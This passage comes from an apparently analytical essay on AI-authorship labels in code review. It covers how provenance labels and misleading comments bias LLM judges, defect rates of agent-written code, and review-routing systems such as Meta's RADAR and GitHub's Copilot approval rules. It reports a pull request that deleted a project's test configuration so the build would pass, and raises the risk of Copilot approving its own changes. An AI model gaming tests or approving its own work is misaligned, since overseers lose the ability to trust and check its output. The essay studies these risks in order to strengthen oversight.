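| AI texts: AI name, compared with human names | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Judge's own family's texts: own name, compared with rivals | +0.02 | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.16 |

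The effects are small, and the judges show no consistent preference for their own names. Claude and Gemini scored "Chen" about 0.05 points below "Sergey", and GPT showed no difference. The own-name effects in Popov may be smaller than those in the story experiment because a filename is a weaker hint than an explicit statement that the work is the judge's own.

The effects on individual texts were larger than the averages. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under a rival's, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. A project therefore couldn't correct for the label by adding a fixed amount to every score.

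The way the judge receives the label also seems to matter. In the main study, Popov put the filename into the prompt as text, and the name "Claude" raised the average score Claude gave the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small check where the model opened an uploaded file, the same name lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49. Other parts of the setup also changed, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, a commit trailer and a sentence in a pull request description may not have the same effect.

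### Surface cues on the same code

Comments in a program can change an AI judge's verdict on it, even though they don't affect how it runs. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected correct and incorrect human solutions to programming problems, removed the original comments and inserted misleading ones. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were right for 200 correct and 200 incorrect Python programs.

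| Comment added | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, incorrect programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 63.1 | 64.2 | 80.7 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2 | 51.0 | 82.8 | 65.3 |
| Author is an expert | 84.6 | 60.8 | 63.2 | 81.3 |
| Author is a beginner | 79.6 | 71.0 | 53.2 | 86.8 |
| Wrong description of the task | 60.5 | 82.5 | 48.7 | 85.5 |

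Most of these comments changed how willing the judge was to approve code in general. After reading that the author was a beginner, GPT-4o caught more of the incorrect programs and also rejected more of the correct ones. Meaningless changes also affected the judges, which usually became more lenient when the team replaced the variable names with random strings of 24 letters.

The models in this test are now old. Asking a judge to write test cases first helped only partly. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it cut the average shift on incorrect programs from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but the shift on correct programs fell only from 5.2 to 4.2. Accuracy without any added comment also dropped, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

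Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a label much closer to a provenance label. Judges saw two answers to a coding task, each with a short note, and chose the better one. When the correct answer was labeled as coming from a GPT judge's own model family, the judge's accuracy barely changed on code-writing tasks (from 80.0% to 79.9%) or code-repair tasks (from 82.9% to 82.1%), but it fell from 77.5% to 74.5% on tasks that involved choosing between tests.

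Calling the correct answer a "refined revision" had a much larger effect, raising the GPT judge's accuracy to 89.2% on code-writing tasks and 92.5% on repair tasks. The note pointed to the right answer, so the increase doesn't mean that the model judged better. When Zhao and colleagues put the note on the wrong answer, the accuracy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, fell from 44% to 17% on code-writing tasks. An agent's description of its patch as refined may therefore influence an AI reviewer more than the patch's trailer does.

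The order of two answers also affects how an AI judge compares them. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that sensitivity to order caused accuracy gaps of 8% to 24% in general-purpose models. This problem is less likely in ordinary code review, which usually involves only one version of a change.

### Lower scores and missed bugs

A change in scores on stories, proposals or essays does not show that an AI reviewer misses more bugs in labelled code. The story task had no right answer, and Popov asked only about the quality of prose. A reviewer could score a patch lower when it is labelled and still list the same bugs.

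A small shift in scores changes few decisions, even when the score decides the outcome. Suppose an AI reviewer approves every patch that scores at least 7 out of 10, and a label lowers every score by 0.11. The verdict changes only for patches that would otherwise have scored between 7 and 7.11, and some of those may deserve rejection. If an AI label worked like the comment about a beginner, the reviewer would catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms.

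Researchers could test how labels affect AI reviewers by taking pull requests with known bugs and randomly giving each one no label, a generic AI label, or a label naming either the reviewer's own model or a competing model. They would then count the bugs the reviewer found and the false alarms it raised in each group.

### Preference for a familiar style

An AI judge can favour its own work without seeing any label. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the models' names hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges ranked it. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 0.32 to 2.94 positions. Answer quality can't explain the gap, because every judge ranked the same text.

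Popov's second study shows a similar pattern for two of its three judges. Under a neutral filename, GPT scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected and Gemini 0.55 higher, while Claude scored its own 0.28 lower. All three differences are larger than any average label effect in his table.

Models that prefer their own code may be favoring a style of writing rather than their own work. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked models to choose between two short Python programs without saying who had written either. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's 63.4% of the time. Claude's preference for its own programs over DeepSeek's was the only clear self-preference in the four pairings they tested.

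Claude Haiku's programs usually included a docstring, a short description inside the code. When only one program in a pair had a docstring, Claude Haiku chose it 84% of the time, and 76% of the time even when both programs came from other models. After Barkhordar and Thapa removed docstrings, comments and type hints and gave the variables neutral names, Claude Haiku's 11.8-point preference for its own code disappeared.

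The models also barely recognised their own programs. When asked whether they had written a given program, they achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on their own code and on other models' code) of between 49% and 58%. Guessing would give 50%. This fits the story experiment, where the material had no style and the judges showed no reliable preference for their own selections until a label identified them.

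### Hiding the label from the AI reviewer

A project can use a label for routing and still hide it from the AI reviewer. Its software would read the trailer, account name and disclosure to decide which review the change needs. It would then remove them from the AI reviewer's copy but keep the explanation of what the change is for.

Hiding the author's name prevents it from influencing the reviewer, but doesn't remove a preference for a familiar style. Ansari and colleagues tested judges with names hidden and with names shown on 200 of their medical questions. The judges favoured their own answers slightly more when the names were hidden, by 1.24 positions compared with 1.15.

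A project could also strip out stylistic cues, including comments, as Barkhordar and Thapa did, but a reviewer needs the comments to check whether they match the code. Some traces of authorship would also remain, since a classifier that Barkhordar and Thapa trained to detect them could still tell GPT-5's cleaned-up code from another model's in 93% to 96% of pairs.

The structure of a conversation can also act as an authorship label. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes a test in which a model rates a patch presented either as a neutral proposal or as its own earlier reply. When an agent writes and reviews a patch in the same session, the patch appears as its own earlier reply, even if the trailer is removed. To avoid this, the project would have to start the review in a new session.

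Having a model review its own work in a new session may not help much by itself. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. When the model that had produced this material reviewed it, its F1 was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a new one, which is not a significant difference.

### Using a reviewer from another model family

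A reviewer from another model family is less likely to share the author's style and may notice different errors. In Song's test, a review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a fresh review by the original Claude model, but the two found partly different errors. Together, one review from each model found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model.

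That gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence, since one review from each model was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The records of the original model's reviews also lack its raw output, which makes the comparison less certain.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of reviewer matters. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each drafted solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each draft, without running it or being told which model had written it, and submitted a final version.

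| Author of the draft | Passed without review | Passed after Claude's review | Passed after Codex's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

A reviewer from a different model family can make code worse. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 failing programs but broke 13 working ones. Claude repaired 26 of Codex's failing programs and broke 5 working ones. A project that switches to another family just to avoid self-preference could therefore get a worse reviewer. However, these reviewers rewrote the code themselves. If a reviewer only reported problems, the author could reject bad advice.

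Using a reviewer from a different model family also doesn't remove a preference that many models share. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers scored AI-written research papers above human-written ones, whichever model did the reviewing. In a check of 15 pairs with especially large score gaps, people judged the human-written paper better in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written paper better in 33.3%.

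A project that uses a reviewer from another model family still has a reason to hide the vendor's name, because the name tells the reviewer that another model wrote the code. In the story experiment, eight of the ten judges gave lower scores under the "another language model" label. Xiang and colleagues tested reviewers without such labels but had no labelled group for comparison, so their results can't show how much hiding the author's name helped.

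## Does AI authorship show which work needs closer review?

Even an accurate label that every reviewer takes seriously improves oversight only if AI-made work is riskier than human work. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have produced mixed results on this. One of the most detailed comparisons found that agents' code needs more bug fixes, while others found no difference, or fewer problems in the agents' code. Where agents' code did worse, the gap was modest, and other facts about a code change seem to predict problems better than AI authorship does.

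### Bug fixes and reverts

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 GitHub repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They traced each added line, whether from an agent or a person, until a later commit changed or deleted it, then classified that commit's purpose. Their model compared lines within the same repository and accounted for file type, such as source code, tests or documentation.

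| Later change to the line | Rate for agents' lines, relative to human lines | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Any correction | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82–1.75 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |

The overall rate of change was not clearly different between agents' lines and human lines, because the interval includes 1, which is compatible with no difference. But agents' lines needed more corrections. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. The estimate for reverts, in which developers undo a change, is too imprecise to show whether the two differ.

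*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports a similar gap for pull requests. Of merged agent pull requests, 4.5% had a verified fix within 30 days. In the same repositories, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's.

Repairs are an imperfect measure of defects, though. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines, and 69.6% of the verified fixes in *Who Finishes the Job?* came from the same agent as the original change. A team that runs agents all day may repair small faults that a busier team would leave alone, which would make its agents' code look worse than it is. File type also doesn't show how difficult the task was.

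Other comparisons found little or no gap. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, balanced by repository and quarter, and found only a negligible difference in how often they introduced bugs. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at one software company. Developers who merged AI-labelled work were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository over the next two weeks. Without data on which files each change touched, the team could not tell whether a fix repaired the earlier work. The team also measured whether AI-labelled changes were themselves reverts, not whether developers later reverted them.

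Revert rates depend heavily on the agent. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched for reverts within 90 days of merging, using pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had rates between 10.5% and 12.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. The five agents' combined rate was about 7.7%, lower than the human rate only because Codex supplied three quarters of their merged pull requests. If Devin had supplied that share instead, the combined rate would have been higher than the human rate. Thousands of the agents' pull requests also came from repositories with no human ones in the sample, so differences between projects may explain part of the result.

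*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found the same kind of split in how often developers reverted commits. Developers reverted Claude Code's commits less often than human ones (1.1% versus 1.6%), but reverted those by another agent, OpenHands, more often than human ones (1.38% versus 1.03%). These figures do not control for the size or purpose of a change.

### Security weaknesses

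The evidence on security is just as mixed. Xia and Miller ran an automatic scanner on every commit and found 1.14 times as many warnings per line in agents' source code as in people's, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. Kraishan searched for eight kinds of risky pattern, such as passwords written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, and a longer change has more room for a risky pattern.

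Without a control for commit size, a comparison of AI and human commits may mostly reflect which tasks people give to AI. Studies disagree about which commits are larger. Robbes and colleagues found that AI-assisted commits tend to be larger than human ones, while *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI were smaller.

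*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) examined more than 500,000 code samples outside real projects. The AI-generated samples had more high-risk vulnerabilities, while the human-written ones had more maintainability problems. However, no project had reviewed the AI samples, which came from models that are now old.

Automatic warnings can also exaggerate the difference between human and AI code. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), human-written Python had 429,247 flagged defects, more than ChatGPT's and fewer than Qwen's. One rule, against using parts of a program meant to be internal, produced 202,259 of these warnings, and open-source developers often break it deliberately. Without those warnings, the human total was about the same as ChatGPT's.

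### How missing labels shrink the gap

Most of these comparisons treat unlabelled work as human, although some of it is AI-made. Suppose that AI-made changes have a defect rate of a, human changes have a rate of h, and a share u of the unlabelled group is really AI-made. The unlabelled group's defect rate is then (1 − u)h + ua. Subtracting this from the labelled group's rate, a, gives

observed gap = (1 − u)(a − h)

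If the defect rate is 6% for AI-written work and 4% for human-written work, and AI wrote 51% of the unlabelled work, the unlabelled group has a defect rate of 5.02%. Comparing that group with work labelled as AI-written would show a gap of about 1 percentage point, when the true gap between AI and human work is 2.

A gap half the size is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 1,900 changes per group if the rates are 6% and 4%, but about 8,500 if they are 6% and 5.02%. A study with 2,275 changes per group, as in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, would probably detect the larger gap but would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the smaller one. If a study finds no difference, AI-made and human work may therefore be equally risky, or the human group may contain a lot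 of AI work.

When studies compare AI-written code with human-written code, the human group can contain a lot of AI-written code. Khosravani and Mockus combined several kinds of evidence and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in one snapshot of public repositories. A search for the agent's own account turned up only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Researchers who relied on that search would have put the other commits, about 822,000, in the human group.

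Xia and Miller acknowledge that hidden AI assistance may have made the difference they measured too small. If 30% of the lines they counted as human were AI-made, and as risky as the lines labelled as AI, the true gap in bug fixes would be about 1.9 percentage points instead of the measured 1.3.

False labels also shrink the observed gap. If a share v of the labelled group is human-made, the observed gap is (1 − u − v)(a − h). In the earlier example of an editor that labelled every commit as AI-made, u was 0.2 and v was 0.8, so the observed gap would be zero however risky AI-made code was.

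Wang and colleagues' study has the same problem, though it used a detector in place of labels. They compared vulnerabilities in files that the detector classified as AI-made or human-written. On a test with equal numbers of each, the detector had a precision of 0.716 and a recall of 0.722, so it wrongly flagged about 29% of human files. In real projects, it classified between 25% and 45% of files as AI-made, depending on the language. For some groups of languages, that share peaked in the third quarter of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Many of these files were probably human-written, so the study is weak evidence about vulnerabilities in AI-made code.

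The formula assumes that labelled and unlabelled AI work are equally risky. If careful contributors are more likely to disclose AI use, the observed gap can reverse. Suppose the defect rate is 4% for labelled AI work, 8% for unlabelled AI work and 4% for human work, and half of all unlabelled work is AI-made. Unlabelled work then has a 6% defect rate overall, so labelled work looks safer even though AI work is riskier than human work on average.

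A project that routes reviews by label has to work with the observed gap, because its reviewers can't sort changes by their true origin.

### When most work is AI-made

Xia and Miller cite company reports that AI produces 75% of Google's new code and close to 30% of Microsoft's codebase, though new code and a whole codebase are not directly comparable. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-made rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026. De Icaza (2026) estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that about 80% of the pull requests he receives for SwiftTerm, his open-source terminal library, involve AI in some way.

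As AI use spreads, the label applies to more of the work, so it becomes less useful for choosing what to review closely. The table shows this for defect rates of 6% for AI-made work and 4% for human work.

| Share of work that is AI-made | Share of all defects in AI-made work | Defect rate of AI-made work, relative to the average | Observed gap if 90% of AI work is labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 1.36 | 1.95 points |
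| 50% | 60% | 1.20 | 1.82 points |
| 80% | 86% | 1.07 | 1.43 points |
| 90% | 93% | 1.03 | 1.05 points |

If labels were perfect and AI made 20% of the work, reviewers who checked every change labelled as AI-made would read 20% of the work, and the work they read would contain 27% of the defects. If AI made 90% of the work, they would read 90% of it to cover 93% of the defects, which is hardly better than choosing at random. They would still have to decide which labelled changes to read first.

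The last column shows that, at the same label coverage, a missing label becomes weaker evidence of human work as AI use grows. When 20% of all work is AI-made and 90% of that is labelled, AI work makes up only 2% of the unlabelled group. When 90% of all work is AI-made, that share rises to 47%, because so little human work is left. A missing label could help identify the rare human changes, but only if almost everyone who used AI disclosed it.

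### What a more detailed label could add

A label might still be useful in such a project if it recorded more than the presence of AI, such as the product's name. Kraishan found that reverts differed more between agents than between agents and people. But a product's track record partly reflects how people use it. Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45% of the Devin pull requests they could classify, but only 21% of its direct commits. A track record can also become outdated when the vendor changes the underlying model.

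The degree of autonomy may be more informative. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that decides which changes can skip human review. It treats automated changes differently according to the process that produced them:

- A fixed rewriting rule that involves no language model can skip review of each change, because staff have already approved the rule.
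- When a language model writes the changes for a larger code migration, RADAR checks each one.
- An agent that works from standing instructions, called a runbook, must also have a clean record for that runbook, with no production incidents in 60 days and few reverts.

Two runbooks that make identical changes can therefore get different treatment if one has a history of reverts. An "AI-made" label alone would not distinguish them.

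A passing test is better evidence if the agent cannot edit the tests or their configuration. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) describes a pull request that removed a project's automatic testing configuration so that the build would pass. Meta excludes runbooks with "test" in their names from automatic merging so that agents don't change the testing system without human oversight.

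A label could also record whether a person tested the change. The practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed wanted evidence beyond automatic tests, and a named person to look after the code after it was merged. Xia and Miller found that when a project's share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, its agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to human code. This is consistent with a benefit from human checking, but projects that skip review may also differ in other ways.

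None of these studies tested whether recording permissions or human testing on a label would improve predictions of defects. Contributors could also claim tests they never ran, and even a session log can't show that a person understood the results.

### Predicting risky changes without a label

Researchers were predicting which code changes would cause defects long before coding agents existed. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), from Amazon's Prime Video, summarises earlier large studies in which the size and complexity of a change were the strongest predictors, and the developer's experience added some information. One earlier model that read both the commit message and the code achieved 85% to 90% of its full performance from the code alone. A reviewing organisation can measure all of this itself, whatever the contributor discloses.

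Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose an AI label were used instead, AI made 10% of the changes, and every label was correct. The label would catch 60% only if AI-made changes were 13.5 times as likely as human ones to cause an incident. If they were 1.5 times as likely, roughly the ratio that Xia and Miller found for bug fixes, it would catch 14%. The comparison is rough because incidents and bug fixes are different outcomes, but the difference is large.

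RADAR combines the score with other checks. It excludes code that falls under financial reporting rules, blocks changes to certain sensitive files, uses automatic test results and has an AI reviewer read the code. Changes that RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. Since RADAR selects changes that already look safe, these figures show that it can separate low-risk work from the rest, but not what would have happened if people had reviewed the same changes.

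RADAR's thresholds also depend on authorship, and they are generally looser for AI. By default, a human-written change must be among the safest 5% by risk score to qualify. Most AI-made changes must be among the safest 20%, and those from runbooks with a strong record must be among the safest 50%. The limits are probably looser for AI because Meta gives these agents narrow, repetitive tasks, while a person's change could do almost anything.

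A risk model can also show reviewers where to look within a change, which a label on a whole commit cannot do. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, used Meta's risk model to highlight the two most suspicious blocks of each change. These blocks contained 26.28% of the changed lines on average. In 53.85% of cases, they covered the lines that experts blamed for an outage, so a reviewer who read only those blocks would have missed the cause nearly half the time.

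### Judging work by its sender

Some maintainers look at the contributor's account before they look at the code. The study by Raskin and colleagues shows how much this can help with "AI slop", a common name for low-value generated work. They searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in their titles or labels. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests, opened in 76 repositories between July 2024 and July 2026. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, accounted for about 42% of them.

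Neither disclosure nor size would have identified most of this work. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9% of the pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. The median pull request added 33 lines and changed two files, much like ordinary pull requests in a study from before AI coding tools. Size may help predict which accepted changes will cause defects, but these pull requests mostly took up maintainers' time, and projects merged only 11 of them.

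The sender's history would have helped with some of the 1,786 pull requests flagged as slop. They came from 1,074 authors, with a median of one each and a maximum of 52. If every project had shared a list and blocked each author after the first flagged pull request, they would have stopped at most 712 (40%), because the other 1,074 were each an author's first in the data. With a separate list for each project, the limit would have been about 580 (32%).

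Maintainers sometimes judge work by the author's account. They gave the author's profile as a reason in 82 cases, and a bot in the Transformers project did so in 12 more. That bot looks for signs like a new account or an unusually high number of copied repositories within 24 hours. In 117 cases, maintainers gave no reason except that the work looked AI-generated, and in 439 they gave no reason at all.

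These counts can't show how accurate such judgements are, because the study includes only pull requests that someone had flagged. To measure the false positive rate, researchers would also need to know how many useful contributions came from accounts with the same features. Some of the flagged work may have come from inexperienced people who used no AI. Only 4.1% of authors protested, but newcomers who felt unwelcome might have left without protesting.

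A record of earlier work is better evidence than the age of an account, but it takes time to build. If a contributor's first 50 changes have no defects, a maintainer can be about 95% confident that the true defect rate is below 6%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the maintainer needs to see about 300 changes without a defect. Meta's runbook agent merges about 3,000 changes a week, so the company can quickly learn which of its busier runbooks are reliable. An occasional human contributor may never send one project enough changes to build such a record.

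An experienced contributor's record may not help if the project's rule concerns only AI use. De Icaza submitted a small bug fix to the Godot game engine that his team had tested in production, and disclosed how he had used AI. The project rejected it under its AI guidelines. He argues that such rules keep useful fixes in private copies of the software. This is his own account of one rejected patch, and he accepts that a project of Godot's size has to protect its volunteer reviewers.

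When judging newcomers, respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey gave more weight to their participation in the current review than to the reputation shown in their profiles. A first-time contributor can answer questions about the code and respond to criticism, but could also paste a reviewer's questions into a chatbot and send back its replies. De Icaza has met contributors who do this, and he now runs two AI reviewers on each patch before reading it closely himself.

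## What happens when oversight is routed by label?

### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

The best-known rule for routing review by label, attributed to Amazon, may never have existed. In March 2026, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that junior and mid-level engineers in Amazon's online shopping business needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Its source was a briefing note from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president. Amazon publicly replied that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools were false. It also told Fortune that it did not require these sign-offs (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Some later commentary, including Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, treats the rule as fact.

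Nobody disputes that Amazon had outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites four severe incidents in one week, one of which stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. Treadwell's note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the Financial Times, someone deleted that reference to AI before the meeting.

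Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that Amazon gave no data for outsiders to check.

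Internal documents obtained by Business Insider describe a different rule. As NDTV summarises them, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems whose failure directly affects customers. Engineers had to get each change reviewed by two people, record it in an approval tool and pass an automatic check against the company's reliability rules. These requirements depend on which system an engineer changes, and they seem to apply equally to code written by hand. The reports of the reset and Amazon's denial could both be accurate.

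The same documents suggest that the reported sign-off rule would have done little to prevent the worst incidents. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Its AI assistant Q contributed to the error, so this was probably the incident with the outdated wiki. If so, a person made the change, and the rule would have applied only if that person counted Q's advice as AI assistance and disclosed it. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without formal approval.

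If the reset kept to its schedule, it ended in June. That month Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued against having people approve AI agents' actions one by one. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, quotes his prediction that reviewers will do a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Hembree adds that Amazon sells services for running agents and would benefit if customers dropped such approvals. It is still plausible that reviewers lose attention, and a senior engineer who had to sign off every AI-assisted change would face the same risk.

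### Rules that other organisations use

GitHub has a rule for its own coding agent that depends on the agent's account, so nobody has to remember to add a label. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked for the change does not count, so someone else has to approve it. GitHub already prevents people from approving their own pull requests, but without the extra rule, a developer could have Copilot write a change, then approve and merge it before anyone else had seen it.

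GitHub also requires a person to approve the agent's workflows, the automatic jobs that run tests and may have access to secrets such as passwords. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares the agent to an outside contributor, whose workflows need the same approval. Since March, administrators have been able to turn this requirement off, because waiting for approval delays the agent's test results. One of the two rules makes sure that a second person looks at the change, and the other keeps unreviewed code from reaching secrets. Neither is based on an assumption that AI-made code has more defects.

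AI can now do part of the reviewer's job too. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot could automatically review pull requests from bots, including GitHub's own agent. A few days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting that lets Copilot's approval count towards the required approvals. It is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Anyone who turns on both features should check whether Copilot can approve a change that Copilot wrote, which would defeat the purpose of requiring a second person.

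Terraform, a program for setting up cloud servers, relies on contributors to report their own AI use. HashiCorp's *AI Usage* asks them to disclose it in the pull request and say specifically what the AI did, for example "Used to refactor existing tests". The project refuses submissions from bot accounts that generate code, so reviewers cannot use an account name to identify an agent's work. HashiCorp applies the same quality standard whatever tools a contributor used, and wants the disclosure to help reviewers understand the intent and check the output.

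A label can therefore change the kind of review without changing the amount. Hora and Robbes quote a similar policy from the AI agent project OpenClaw, which asks for transparency "so reviewers know what to look for". A wrong label does less harm when it is used this way, since every change still gets a review. But reviewers in the eye-tracking study disagreed about what to look for in AI-made code, so a project would have to tell them.

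### A worked comparison

A hypothetical project shows how much routing by label can gain. It receives 1,000 changes, 600 made by AI and 400 by people. Only 180 of the AI changes are labelled, and none of the human changes are. Defects occur in 6% of the AI changes and 4% of the human changes, so 36 + 16 = 52 changes are defective.

The project has time to review 180 changes closely. Close review catches 80% of defects, and the light review that everything else gets catches 30%. If d is the number of defective changes among the 180, the expected catch is

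0.8d + 0.3(52 − d) = 15.6 + 0.5d

Light review of every change would catch 15.6 defective changes, and each defective change that gets close review adds 0.5 to that total. The methods therefore differ only in how many defective changes they place among the 180 sent to close review.

| How the project chooses the 180 changes | Defective changes among them | Defects caught, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
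| At random | 9.4 | 20.3 |
| By label, if labelled work is as risky as other AI work | 10.8 | 21.0 |
| By label, if careful people label and careless people don't | 3.6 | 17.4 |
| By label, if careless people leave labels on and careful people remove them | 18.0 | 24.6 |
| By a risk score that finds 40% of the defects | 20.8 | 26.0 |

Compared with random choice, routing by label catches 0.7 more defects and routing by risk score catches 5.7 more. The 40% is an assumption, but it is modest compared with the example Meta's engineers gave for their risk score. Labels would match the risk score here only if labelled changes had a defect rate of 11.6%, about three times the rate of all other changes.

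Labeling more of the AI-made changes would not help this project catch more defects. Even if all 600 had labels, its reviewers could still examine only 180 closely. With nothing else to go on, they would pick those at random, find the same 6% defect rate and catch the same 21.0 defects.

In the third row, the total is still 52, but the assumption is that the people who disclose AI use are also the ones who check its output. Their labelled changes have a defect rate of 2%, and unlabelled AI-made changes have a rate of 7.7%. The project then most closely reviews some of its safest changes and catches fewer defects than it would by chance. It would catch 20.9 defects if it ignored the labelled changes and picked 180 of the others at random.

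The fourth row assumes the opposite, with a defect rate of 10% for labelled work. Developers of Bitcoin Core, Bitcoin's main software, raised this possibility in *doc: add AGENTS.md* (2025), a discussion of a file that would tell agents to add Assisted-by trailers. One concern was that contributors might disclose AI use by accident. A project member, maflcko, considered that one of the file's uses, arguing that contributors who want to hide their AI use but don't read their own commit messages have only themselves to blame, since the project already requires them to understand what they submit. An accidental trailer would then be a useful sign of carelessness until contributors learned to check for trailers.

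Maintainers cannot easily tell from a project's own records which of these cases applies, because they review some changes more closely than others. In the second row of the table, close review finds defects in 4.8% of labelled changes, and light review finds them in 1.5% of the rest. Labelled changes appear to be three times as risky, although their true defect rate is only 1.2 times as high, and the maintainers would conclude that their rule was working very well. In the third row the figures are 1.6% and 1.8%. The two groups look almost equally risky, so the maintainers would see little reason to change the rule, although unlabelled changes are really three times as likely to be defective.

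### Extra review for labelled work

Amazon's reported rule is an example of the simplest design, which gives extra review only to labelled work. This design needs only a search for the label, but it relies entirely on that label, so any labelling error misdirects the review.

If half of the 180 labels in the example went missing and the project left the spare reviewers idle, the catch would fall from 21.0 to 18.3. If 60 of the 180 labels were mistakenly attached to human-made changes, it would fall to 20.4, almost the same as choosing changes at random. Leaving labels off to avoid the extra review does the most damage, because the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do it.

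Complete and honest labels cause a different problem, because reviewers then have to read all 600 AI-made changes closely. If the workload wears them down in the way Brandwine describes, and they catch only 45% of the defects in those changes, the project would catch 21.0 defects in total, the same number as it did with 180 careful reviews.

### Strict review by default

A project can instead review every change closely unless there is evidence that it needs less. That evidence might be a test result the reviewer can reproduce, the fact that the change affects only low-risk files, or the record of the automated process that made the change. HashiCorp promotes a commercial version of Terraform on this basis, saying it replaces controls "left to judgment" with mandatory checks on every run. An agent's change starts in an isolated environment and reaches the live system only after a person approves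 the merge.

A missing label does no harm under this design, because unlabeled contributions don't get lighter review. Contributors who want a quicker review have to supply something that a reviewer can check. False labels matter only if a label can get a contribution lighter review, as "human-written" might in a project that distrusts AI.

The design's weak point is false or shallow evidence. An agent can write a test that repeats the mistake in its code, and a contributor can split a risky change into several small ones that each look harmless. The design also takes a lot of work. To stay within 180 close reviews, the example project would have to find good reasons to release the other 820 changes. If the evidence were as informative as the risk score, the project would catch 26.0 defects. If it ran out of time and released changes more or less at random, it would catch only 20.3. Uncertain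 changes wait in a queue until there is enough evidence to release them, which is safer than letting them through but hard on newcomers who don't know what evidence to provide.

### Risk scores that include provenance

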